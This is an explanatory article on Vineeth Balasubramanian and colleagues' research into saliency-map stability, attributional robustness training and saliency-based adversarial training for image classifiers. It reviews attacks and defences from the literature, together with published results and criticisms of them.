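# Vineeth N Balasubramanian's work on saliency maps, attributional robustness and adversarial robustness

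## Background: how a small change can alter a model's answer or its explanation

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and computes a raw score, or logit, for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest logit is the model's answer. Computing the scores takes millions of multiplications, so nobody can tell why the model gave an answer just by inspecting the network. Researchers instead compute a saliency map (or attribution map), which gives every input pixel a score meant to show how much that pixel mattered to the answer. A doctor could use such a map to check whether a model's diagnosis from a scan is based on the suspicious tissue or on something irrelevant beside it.

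A change too small for a person to notice can flip a model's answer, or it can leave the answer alone and rearrange the saliency map. Vineeth N Balasubramanian, a computer scientist in India, has worked on both weaknesses with several groups of co-authors. Much of their work starts from the premise that if two images look the same and the model gives them the same answer, their maps should match too. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019) state this premise in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*. Even if it is right, a match may not be a reason to trust the maps.

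Balasubramanian is a Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research India and a professor of computer science, currently on leave, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT), Hyderabad, according to his page there. His curriculum vitae dates his move to Microsoft to October 2024, after most of this work had come out. In 2021 Google gave him a research award for a project on connecting explainability and adversarial robustness. He had earlier co-written *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which describes a method for drawing heat maps over the image regions behind a network's answer. Singh and colleagues' published paper lists Mayank Singh, Nupur Kumari, Abhishek Sinha and Balaji Krishnamurthy at Adobe's Media and Data Science Research Lab, and Puneet Mangla and Balasubramanian at IIT Hyderabad. Most of them had already written *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*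 (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019), on networks whose inner layers remain easy to attack after training has made them more robust at the input. Mangla and Balasubramanian later wrote *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020) with Vedant Singh, using saliency maps to make a model's answers more robust to attack.

### Two ways to compute a saliency map

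The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. Write f(x) for the logit of the model's answer on image x. The score of pixel i is then the derivative

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network yields the scores for all pixels at once.

The input gradient can miss a pixel's contribution where the logit has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the one-pixel example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the map gives the pixel no credit, although the pixel is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

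Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank baseline image x′, usually all black, to the real image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. That is exactly the rise in the output. The same accounting works for any number of pixels, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the property completeness:

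Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, if f = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), IG gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method, an older rule from economics, gives each variable ½. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one. They had turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish errors in the map from errors in the model, a problem that still hasn't been fully solved.

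### The two attacks

Let δ be the change that an attacker makes to the image, and let ε be the perturbation budget, the most by which any pixel may change. A common choice is 8/255 of the brightness range, so that a pixel of brightness 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The attack on the answer is then an optimisation problem, with L the model's loss (its error on the correct class y):

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

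An attribution attack has a different target and an extra constraint. With A(x) for the saliency map and D for some measure of the difference between two maps, the attacker must

maximise D(A(x + δ), A(x)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and with the same answer on x + δ as on x.

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its correct answers under an attack meant to change them. Attributional robustness is how little its saliency maps change under an attack meant to alter the maps while leaving the answers the same. Checking accuracy will therefore reveal a successful attack on the answers but not one on the maps.

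The standard way to solve the first problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj pulls the input back into the allowed region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how close PGD comes to the worst case by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

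The same researchers used this attack to build a defence called adversarial training. It chooses the model parameters θ to minimise the worst loss within the budget, averaged over the training images: min over θ of the average of max over δ of L. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of images and trains on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. The drawbacks are that every training step needs a fresh round of attacks and that accuracy on ordinary images drops. In the latent-layer experiments of Kumari and colleagues, it fell from 95.01% to 87.25% on CIFAR-10.

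Attribution attacks can take the same kind of steps, but they need second derivatives, because the map is already a first derivative. Most networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Attackers therefore usually replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that closely follows it, while searching for δ, and then try the finished image on the original network.

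### Measuring how far a map has moved

Two measures of D became standard. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that remain in the top k after the attack. Kendall's tau compares the whole ranking. It is the number of pixel pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

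Suppose an image has four pixels, ranked A, B, C, D before an attack and B, A, D, C after it. The top two are still A and B, so the top-2 intersection is 100%, but the top pixel has changed, so the top-1 intersection is zero. Of the six pairs of pixels, A and B swap order, as do C and D, while the other four pairs keep theirs, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. The same attack can therefore look harmless, moderate or total depending on the measure. Balasubramanian and other co-authors later questioned whether these measures suit images at all.

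### What the attacks did to saliency maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, ran the first systematic attacks on maps. They took 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and attacked three methods: the input gradient, IG and DeepLIFT. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the top k pixels, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. A targeted version moved the map's focus to a chosen region. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, it made the map for a picture of a trailer truck highlight a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but the attacks still altered its maps.

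As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise of the same size as their attacks. On average, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. Taken at face value, this is a serious problem, because scanners and cameras add noise to every picture. But Ghorbani and colleagues also noted that the noise changed local areas of the maps without much altering their overall shape, so part of the loss probably reflects how strict the measure is.

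Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choosing. They searched for an altered image x̃ that minimises

‖A(x̃) − target‖² + γ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

where g is the network's full output and γ sets how strongly to hold it still. For each of six saliency methods they attacked 100 ImageNet images, using a few thousand steps per image. In one illustration a photograph of a dog received the saliency map of a cat; in another the map spelled out the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". None of the classifications changed, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth. This takes full access to the network and a good deal of computing, so it says little about accidents. It does mean that a convincing map is no evidence that nobody has tampered with the image.

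Both groups traced the weakness to curvature. The images that give exactly the same logit form a surface, and the input gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the logit. Dombrowski and colleagues proved, for networks with softplus in place of ReLU, that the normalised gradient map can change by at most the largest curvature times the distance moved along the surface. A smoother softplus lowers this bound, so they proposed computing the map on a smoothed copy of the network. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images and made new attacks harder.

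Whether similar images should have matching maps depends on whether the saliency method or the network is at fault. Ghorbani and colleagues insisted that their results do not show saliency methods to be broken. The input gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one point both before and after the attack, and that sensitivity really has changed. On that view, two images that look alike may have different maps that are both accurate, and forcing the maps to agree would hide something true about the model. Smoothing only the map raises this concern, because the smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that gave the answer. The way around this is to train a network whose sensitivities are themselves stable, as Singh and colleagues chose to do.

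### Why researchers linked the two kinds of robustness

Work on the link between adversarial robustness and saliency maps began with *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other features that a person would pick out, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping.

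Tsipras and colleagues used a toy problem to explain why a robust model's gradients might look more like the object. They gave a classifier one feature that agrees with the correct label 95% of the time and many others that are each only weakly correlated with it. Combining the weak features gives over 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of them with a small change to the input. They proved that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A robust model therefore has to give up the weak features and rely on the strong one. If the strong features in photographs tend to be the ones people see, the model's gradients will look more like the object. This is plausible, but the evidence on gradients was a set of images judged by eye, and Tsipras and colleagues called those experiments "only exploratory".

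Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the eye with a number. Their alignment is the dot product of the image and its input gradient, ignoring sign and divided by the gradient's length:

alignment(x) = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

(Later work often also divides by the length of the image, which gives the cosine of the angle between the two.) They measured robustness as the distance from the image to the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes.

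For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, the alignment between an image and the gradient equals the image's distance from the decision boundary. Suppose the score is w · x with w = (3, 4), the answer is the sign of the score, and the image is x = (2, 1). The gradient is w, which has length 5, and its dot product with x is 6 + 4 = 10, so the alignment is 10/5 = 2. The boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0, and the nearest point on it is (0.8, −0.6), also at distance 2. Adding a constant breaks the equality. If the score is w · x − 5, the distance drops to 1 but the alignment is still 2.

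The linear case also shows that getting from alignment to stable maps in a real network requires a further argument. The linear classifier's gradient is (3, 4) at every image, so no attack can change its map, even at x = (4, −2.9), which is only 0.08 from the boundary and has an alignment of 0.08. Alignment here tracks the safety of the answer perfectly but has no bearing on the stability of the map.

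For networks with many classes, Etmann and colleagues could prove only an inequality:

distance ≤ alignment + ‖x‖ · ‖ĝ† − ĝ‖ + |β†| / ‖g†‖

The distance is an estimate that treats the network as linear near x, and it agreed closely with the distances that attacks found. The vector g is the gradient of the winning logit, and g† is the gradient of its lead over the nearest rival class. The hats mean that these vectors have been scaled to length one. β† is the part of that lead that comes from the network's constant terms. The two extra terms are zero in the simple linear case. When they are large, an image can be far from the boundary even with poor alignment. Because the inequality gives only an upper bound on the distance, good alignment doesn't guarantee that an image is far from the boundary.

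Their experiments confirmed that robustness and alignment are linked, but only loosely. They trained a series of networks with an increasingly heavy penalty on the loss gradient, which makes networks more robust, and compared them on ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance, but within any single network the two were not correlated from image to image. On MNIST, the image-by-image correlation was high, but the median alignment stopped rising once the networks became robust enough. So, at least for photographs, the link holds only on average over images, and a well-aligned map on one picture is almost no evidence of how safe the answer on that picture is.

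Etmann and colleagues nonetheless suggested that one might train for alignment directly by penalising ‖x‖²‖∇f(x)‖² − (x · ∇f(x))², which is zero when the image and the gradient point the same way. They warned that any benefit would be hard to interpret. In the linear example, the penalty is 5 × 25 − 100 = 25. Halving w cuts it to 6.25 without changing the angle, so training could remove much of the penalty just by shrinking the network's gradients.

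## Training a network so that its saliency maps stay stable

The most direct way to stabilise a saliency map is to penalise the network during training whenever the map moves. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, did this with IG. They ran the IG path from the original image x to a perturbed image x′, where the usual path starts from a black image, and they attributed the change in the loss instead of the change in a logit. Training then minimised the average, over the training images, of

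L(x, y) + λ · max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

Here the maximum is over all x′ within the perturbation budget, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute scores, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Adversarial training is a weak version of this. By completeness, the scores along the path from x to x′ sum to L(x′, y) − L(x, y). If the penalty added up the scores with their signs, and λ were 1, the two L(x, y) terms would cancel and leave max L(x′, y), the quantity adversarial training minimises. But signed scores can offset each other. If one pixel scores +3 and another −3, the scores sum to 0 although their absolute values sum to 6. A network can therefore do well at adversarial training while its maps still change considerably.

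On photographs of 17 kinds of flower, the best version of the method kept 66.33% of the top 1,000 pixels in place under attack, compared with 55.87% for adversarial training and 8.12% for ordinary training. But the optimisation was difficult. When training stopped on MNIST, the penalty was still 10 to 20, while the ordinary loss was about 1. In deeper networks gradient descent became very unstable, which Chen and colleagues linked to the second derivatives the penalty requires. Singh and colleagues thought this instability limited the method's use in computer vision, and they looked for a penalty that did not compare two maps.

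### The bound behind ART

Their method, Attributional Robustness Training (ART), trains the input gradient to resemble the image. The idea is that if the map at x looks like x, and the map at x + δ looks like x + δ, then the two maps must look like each other, because the two images are almost the same. Write g(x) for the input gradient of the correct class's logit. Then

g(x + δ) − g(x) = [g(x + δ) − (x + δ)] − [g(x) − x] + δ

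The triangle inequality, by which the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, gives

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ‖g(x) − x‖ + ‖δ‖

The first two terms on the right are both distances between an image and its gradient, at points within the budget. Neither can exceed the largest such distance, so

max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 max ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + max ‖δ‖

This holds for any network, but the image plays no special part in it. Take any vector v that stays fixed while the attacker varies δ. The same inequality gives

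‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − v‖ + ‖v − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 max ‖g(x + δ) − v‖

which even does without the last term. The vector v could be a picture of something else entirely, or zero, in which case one could lower the bound just by shrinking the gradients. A single v for every training image would leave the gradient no room to vary from picture to picture, so a useful target has to depend on the image. It does not have to be the image. The case for that choice rests on the observation that the gradients of adversarially robust networks tend to align with the image, which Singh and colleagues gave as their motivation.

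Later work suggests that training gradients to match other targets also works, at least for protecting the network's predictions. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained each class's gradient to point from the current image towards a representative of that class, such as the average of its training images. They also tried target gradients from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Their networks became about as robust as adversarially trained ones without seeing any perturbed images in training. However, in the experiments in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), gradients looked natural to the eye only in networks of intermediate robustness, not in weakly or excessively robust ones.

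### The loss and the training step

Taken literally, the bound requires the gradient to match the image in size as well as in direction, although the size of a gradient has nothing to do with the brightness of a picture. Singh and colleagues therefore used the cosine distance, which ignores size:

d(g, x) = 1 − (g · x) / (‖g‖ ‖x‖)

The distance d is 0 when the gradient and the image point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. For unit vectors, the squared Euclidean distance is 2d, so the triangle argument still works for directions. Unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, and the main term of the bound, 2√(2d), is below 2 only when d is below 0.5. The bound is therefore informative only if the cosine between gradient and image exceeds 0.5 everywhere within the budget.

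The loss that ART minimises also involves a rival class, the wrong class with the highest logit. It is a triplet loss, a standard device for pulling one thing towards a reference point while pushing another away:

L_attr = log(1 + exp(−(d_rival − d_true)))

Here d_true is the cosine distance between the image and the gradient of the correct class's logit, and d_rival is the same distance for the rival class. If d_true is 0.04 and d_rival is 1, the loss is log(1 + e^−0.96), or about 0.32. If the two distances swap, the loss rises to about 1.28.

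The loss depends only on the difference between the distances, so it is only loosely connected to the bound. If d_true is 1 and d_rival is 1.96, the loss is again 0.32, but the correct class's gradient is now perpendicular to the image and the bound is useless. A low loss therefore does not guarantee a stable map, and the case for ART depends on experiments.

Each training step goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around each training image.
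2. Take three steps of 1.5/255 in the direction that raises L_attr, pulling any stray pixel back into the budget after each step.
3. At the resulting image, find the rival class and compute the input gradients of the two logits.
4. Update the network's weights to lower the classification loss plus λ · L_attr, both measured at that image, with λ = 0.5.

Step 2 is a PGD attack that searches for the image with the worst alignment, whether or not that image fools the classifier. Like an attribution attack, this training needs second derivatives, so ART replaces ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β with β = 50, when computing L_attr. The classification loss still uses ReLU. Using more than three attack steps did not improve performance further. Raising λ made both the maps and the predictions more robust up to about 0.75, with some loss of ordinary accuracy.

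Training of this kind still requires a lot of computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, report that methods that explicitly penalise curvature need about four times as much computation as standard training. They found that a larger learning rate in ordinary training also made gradient maps more stable, with almost no extra computation. This improvement often did not extend to maps built from the attention weights of transformers, the architecture behind many newer image models.

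### What ART achieved

Singh and colleagues attacked IG maps using Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack with a budget of 8/255. They compared ART with ordinary training and adversarial training on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and the flower dataset. All figures are percentages, with Kendall's tau multiplied by 100. The PGD column gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on the network's predictions.

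| Images | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.26 | 0 | 40.25 | 49.17 |
| | Adversarial | 87.32 | 44.07 | 69.00 | 72.27 |
| | ART | 89.84 | 37.58 | 92.90 | 91.76 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 95.66 | 0 | 60.43 | 56.50 |
| | Adversarial | 92.84 | 50.12 | 39.67 | 55.56 |
| | ART | 95.47 | 43.56 | 61.37 | 72.60 |
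| GTSRB | Ordinary | 99.43 | 19.9 | 68.74 | 76.48 |
| | Adversarial | 98.36 | 87.49 | 86.13 | 88.42 |
| | ART | 98.47 | 84.66 | 91.96 | 89.34 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 93.91 | 0 | 38.22 | 56.43 |
| | Adversarial | 92.64 | 69.85 | 80.84 | 84.14 |
| | ART | 93.21 | 33.08 | 79.84 | 84.87 |

On CIFAR-10, ART beat adversarial training by 24 points on top-k intersection and had better ordinary accuracy, though its accuracy under attack was 6.5 points lower. Under the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, ART kept 70.64% of the top pixels, compared with 31.81% for adversarial training. ART's accuracy under attack barely changed when the attack ran for 500 steps instead of 40, and a gradient-free attack did no better. This makes it less likely that the defence worked only by giving attackers useless gradients.

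ART's results were weaker on other datasets. On SVHN, its top-k intersection was less than a point above that of ordinary training, although its Kendall's tau was 16 points higher. On the flower dataset, ART and adversarial training had equally stable maps, but ART's accuracy under attack was less than half as high (33.08% against 69.85%). The flower test set has only 136 images, so small differences mean little, but ART classified 45 of them correctly under attack and adversarial training classified 95.

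Testing with IG may also make ART look better than it is. ART's bound concerns the input gradient, and when Singh and colleagues attacked ART's input-gradient maps on CIFAR-10, top-k intersection was 76.07%, compared with 92.90% for IG maps. An ordinary network scored 13.72% on input-gradient maps. One likely reason for the higher IG score is that IG multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which an attacker can barely change.

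Singh and colleagues compared ART with its predecessor using flower and traffic-sign results taken from Chen and colleagues' paper, which used smaller networks. On the flowers, adversarial training alone scored 55.87% with the smaller network and 80.84% with the larger one. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) noticed the same effect of network size in their own results in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*. Much of ART's 13-point lead over the earlier method on the flowers (79.84% against 66.33%) could therefore come from the larger network.

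An independent re-run by Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, was less favourable still. They trained ART on a smaller network, attacked its maps for 200 steps instead of 50, and counted the top 1,000 values instead of the top 100. On CIFAR-10, ART's top-k intersection was 70.44%, slightly below the 72.21% of plain adversarial training, although its Kendall's tau was higher (0.69 against 0.56). On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, ART's top-k intersection was below that of ordinary training. Several settings changed at once, so it's hard to say which of them removed ART's earlier 24-point lead, but the lead does not hold in general.

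None of these figures is a guarantee for a particular image, either. Wang and Kong (2023) made this objection to ART and similar methods in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, and derived a limit that can be computed for each image. If the map changes roughly linearly near x, a perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε can move it by at most ε times the largest singular value of the map's derivative. If ε instead limits the change to each pixel value, the simplest version of the limit grows with the square root of the number of input values, a factor of about 55 on CIFAR-10, so they also derived tighter versions. More than 10 million attacks stayed within their limits.

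### Which part of the method did the work

Singh and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on simpler objectives, which makes it possible to test the theory behind ART against its results.

| Objective | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gradient itself | 74.78 | 71.40 | 91.34 | 15.15 |
| The bound, Euclidean distance | 68.41 | 69.75 | 91.66 | 16.64 |
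| The bound, cosine distance | 91.25 | 89.28 | 89.21 | 35.95 |
| Full triplet loss | 92.90 | 91.76 | 89.84 | 37.50 |

Minimising the bound as derived worked less well than minimising the gradient change directly, and gave no better top-k intersection than adversarial training. Switching to cosine distance produced the large gain, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the mismatch in scale between images and gradients. Adding the rival class raised top-k intersection by less than two points. Most of ART's success therefore comes from aligning the gradient with the image, and little of it from the triangle inequality. The cosine version also more than doubled accuracy under attack, as expected if alignment and adversarial robustness are linked.

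Stable saliency maps and resistance to adversarial attack improve together only up to a point, so someone using this method has to choose how much of one to give up for the other. When Singh and colleagues made the attack in step 2 maximise the classification loss as well as L_attr, accuracy under PGD rose from 37.58% to 52.31%, above the 44.07% of adversarial training. But top-k intersection fell from 92.90% to 74.24%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 85.33%.

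### Whether a stable map protects the answer

Singh and colleagues gave a short argument that stable maps should make the answers robust too. Let A be a saliency method that satisfies completeness, so that its scores sum to the correct class's logit (taking the logit of the baseline as zero). Then

|f(x)_y − f(x′)_y| = |Σⱼ A(x)ⱼ − Σⱼ A(x′)ⱼ| ≤ Σⱼ |A(x)ⱼ − A(x′)ⱼ|

If the scores barely change in total, the correct class's logit can't change much.

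The argument works for IG but not for the input gradient, whose scores do not sum to the logit. It also covers only one logit. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and a rival class has 4, and the scores for the correct class change by at most 0.5 in total. The correct logit then stays at 4.5 or above, but the rival logit could still rise to 6 and change the prediction.

The usual measures of stability also don't capture the sum in the inequality, because they depend only on rankings. If an attack shrinks a map's scores from (4, 2) to (0.4, 0.2), top-k intersection and Kendall's tau are still perfect, but the logit drops from 6 to 0.6. Wang and Kong made the same point about cosine similarity between maps, so they combined it with adversarial training.

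In *FAR*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020) trained networks whose saliency maps were largely stable under attack but whose predictions were not. One of their methods, AAT, trains for high correlation between the IG maps before and after an attack, and correlation does not depend on the overall scale of a map. On Fashion-MNIST, the trained network kept 80% of its top pixels under attribution attacks, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.01%. On MNIST, the figures were 76% and zero. They concluded that adversarial robustness makes maps more stable, but that making maps more stable improves adversarial robustness only to a limited extent.

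### Objections to the image as a target

Ivankay and colleagues also objected to alignment itself, partly on the grounds that its link to robustness holds strictly only where the network is locally linear. This is a fair criticism of the link between alignment and the distance to the decision boundary, but it does not apply to ART's bound, which relies on the triangle inequality and so does not require linearity.

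Their complaint about black pixels is more serious. A black pixel has the value 0, so it adds nothing to the dot product of image and gradient, whatever its gradient is. They argued that ART therefore gives the network no target at such pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image. This isn't quite right for the cosine, because a nonzero gradient at a black pixel still lengthens g, which lowers the cosine. With the image (1, 0), the gradient (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 and the gradient (1, 0) has a cosine of 1, so training pushes the black pixel's gradient towards zero. That may be worse than having no target, because the black gaps on the left of a 3 distinguish it from an 8, and this training pushes the network to be insensitive to them.

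The target also depends on how brightness is encoded. If black is −1 instead of 0, ART encourages negative gradients at black pixels, and if black is 0.2 it encourages positive ones, although the picture is the same. Ivankay and colleagues trained ART with both the 0 to 1 and the −1 to 1 scale, and it did poorly with both. On MNIST its top-k intersection was 52% and 58%, against 76% for AAT. On Fashion-MNIST it was 48% and 50%, against 71% for adversarial training and 80% for AAT. But on a subset of ImageNet photographs, ART had the most stable maps of the methods they tested, with a top-k intersection of 92%. Its accuracy under attack there was 67.7%, almost the same as adversarial training's. The weakness may therefore be mostly limited to images with large areas of pure black.

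Sarkar and colleagues, from Balasubramanian's own group, raised a related objection. They argued that ART fails when the object is darker than its surroundings, or when there are bright pixels anywhere outside it. For example, if a crow's pixels are at 0.1 and the snow around it is at 0.9, a gradient perfectly aligned with the image gives each snow pixel nine times the score of a crow pixel, so the map highlights the background. They proposed regularizers that do not use the image as a target, but they did not demonstrate the failure. Because ART's code was not public at the time, they compared their method only with ART's published figures.

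How much the objection matters depends on preprocessing. Singh and colleagues subtracted the mean brightness from their CIFAR-10 images before training. If they computed the alignment on those values, a very dark pixel would have a large negative value and receive a large negative gradient, which would still stand out in a map that ignores sign. Objects of average brightness would disappear instead.

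The closest thing to a test is an experiment on locating birds, which Singh and colleagues ran before the objection appeared. They trained networks to name 200 species without showing them where the bird was. They then drew a box around the highlighted part of each gradient map and counted it as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. With ART, 82.65% of the boxes were correct, against 66.73% with adversarial training and 50.2% with ordinary training, but accuracy at naming the species fell from 81.12% to 77.51%. If the maps simply followed brightness, there should be more failures on dark birds against a bright sky. However, the improvement did not extend to class activation maps, an older kind of heat map drawn from a network's last layers, which located 58.87% of the birds with ART and 60.37% with ordinary training. Since ART trains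 the gradient to look like the picture, a map that covers the whole bird is also weak evidence that the network needs the whole bird to name it. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the dark-object objection or the obvious test of it, scoring dark and light birds separately.

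## Using saliency maps to make a model's answers more robust

ART was meant to stabilise saliency maps, but it also made the network's answers harder to attack. Mangla and colleagues aimed for that second effect directly. Adversarial training needs fresh attacks at every step, but if a saliency map already shows which way to push each pixel, one could compute the map once and use it instead of those attacks. They called this Saliency-based Adversarial Training (SAT).

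### Why a saliency map resembles an attack

Let f_c be the logit of the correct class and f_j the logit of a rival. Close to an image x, a ReLU network is roughly linear, so a small change e alters each logit by the dot product of e and that logit's gradient. The answer switches to the rival once

e · (∇f_j(x) − ∇f_c(x)) > f_c(x) − f_j(x)

The right-hand side is the correct class's lead. The shortest e that erases that lead points along ∇f_j − ∇f_c. With only two classes, one can treat the rival's logit as the negative of the correct class's logit, so the direction becomes −∇f_c, which is the correct class's saliency map with its signs reversed.

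With more classes, one would first have to find the rival class that is easiest to reach. Mangla and colleagues skipped this search and used −∇f_c, arguing that it is a sensible choice on average if every rival is equally likely to be the nearest. That is a strong assumption, since a network is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a truck, and leaving out the rival's gradient, ∇f_j, can matter a lot. Suppose an image has two pixels, with ∇f_c = (1, 0.1) and ∇f_j = (2, −1). The reversed map would darken both pixels by ε, which cuts class c's lead over class j by only 0.1ε. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by the same amount cuts it by 2.1ε. Still, when Mangla and colleagues perturbed images along the reversed map, accuracy fell for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so the approximation does find some of their weakness.

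They had also noticed that the perturbations PGD finds look random early in adversarial training and later concentrate on the parts of the image that identify the class. SAT imitates this by mixing the map with noise. In epoch t (the t-th pass through the training images), it changes pixel i by ε₀δᵢ, where ε₀ is 8/255 and

δᵢ = zᵢ with probability αᵗ, or −sᵢ with probability 1 − αᵗ

Here zᵢ is +1 or −1 at random and sᵢ is the pixel's saliency score. They chose α so that α¹⁰ = 0.6, which makes 60% of the changes random after 10 epochs and about 8% after 50.

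Some datasets include boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects. SAT can use these as crude maps, with a score of 1 inside the object and −1 outside. The rule then darkens the object by 8 brightness levels and lightens the background by 8 in every picture. This change takes almost no computation, but a real attack would brighten some object pixels and darken others.

### How much of the gain comes from noise

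CIFAR-10 has no bounding boxes, so Mangla and colleagues took the maps from a separately trained teacher network. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed correct under a 5-step PGD attack, for three perturbation budgets. The "fine" maps come from guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that keeps only the paths with a positive influence on the logit. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's predictions on the original and attacked images. PGD-SAT and TRADES-SAT use either a SAT perturbation or a computed attack, selected at random.

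| Training on CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.71 | 10.36 | 0.28 |
| Random noise | 61.23 | 22.85 | 2.56 |
| SAT, box maps (best teacher at 1/255) | 60.00 | 22.94 | 1.96 |
| SAT, fine maps, ordinary ResNet-10 teacher | 10.87 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| SAT, fine maps, adversarially trained ResNet-10 teacher | 63.33 | 26.79 | 3.69 |
| PGD adversarial training | 77.89 | 73.10 | 61.18 |
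| PGD adversarial training with noise | 82.23 | 74.97 | 55.04 |
| PGD-SAT, adversarially trained ResNet-10 teacher | 80.72 | 75.07 | 62.49 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 73.25 | 47.03 |
| TRADES with noise | 81.69 | 74.96 | 60.05 |
| TRADES-SAT, adversarially trained ResNet-10 teacher | 80.65 | 75.38 | 63.46 |

At the smallest budget, SAT with the best single teacher gained 15.6 points over no defence, but random noise alone gained 13.5. The remaining two points depended on a teacher that had gone through PGD adversarial training, so SAT still relied on that compute-heavy step. At 4/255, half the usual budget, SAT got 3.69% of answers right, compared with 61.18% for adversarial training. Mangla and colleagues did not list accuracy on unmodified images beside these figures, so it's hard to tell how much of that accuracy was lost in exchange for the extra robustness.

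Fine maps from an ordinary teacher were much worse than no defence. One possible reason is that each image's map is fixed and computed from the correct class, so the network could learn to recognise the class from the perturbation, which is absent at test time. Mangla and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did observe that SAT without any noise gives poor robustness. They attributed this to the fixed maps, because training then amounts to using a shifted copy of the original images.

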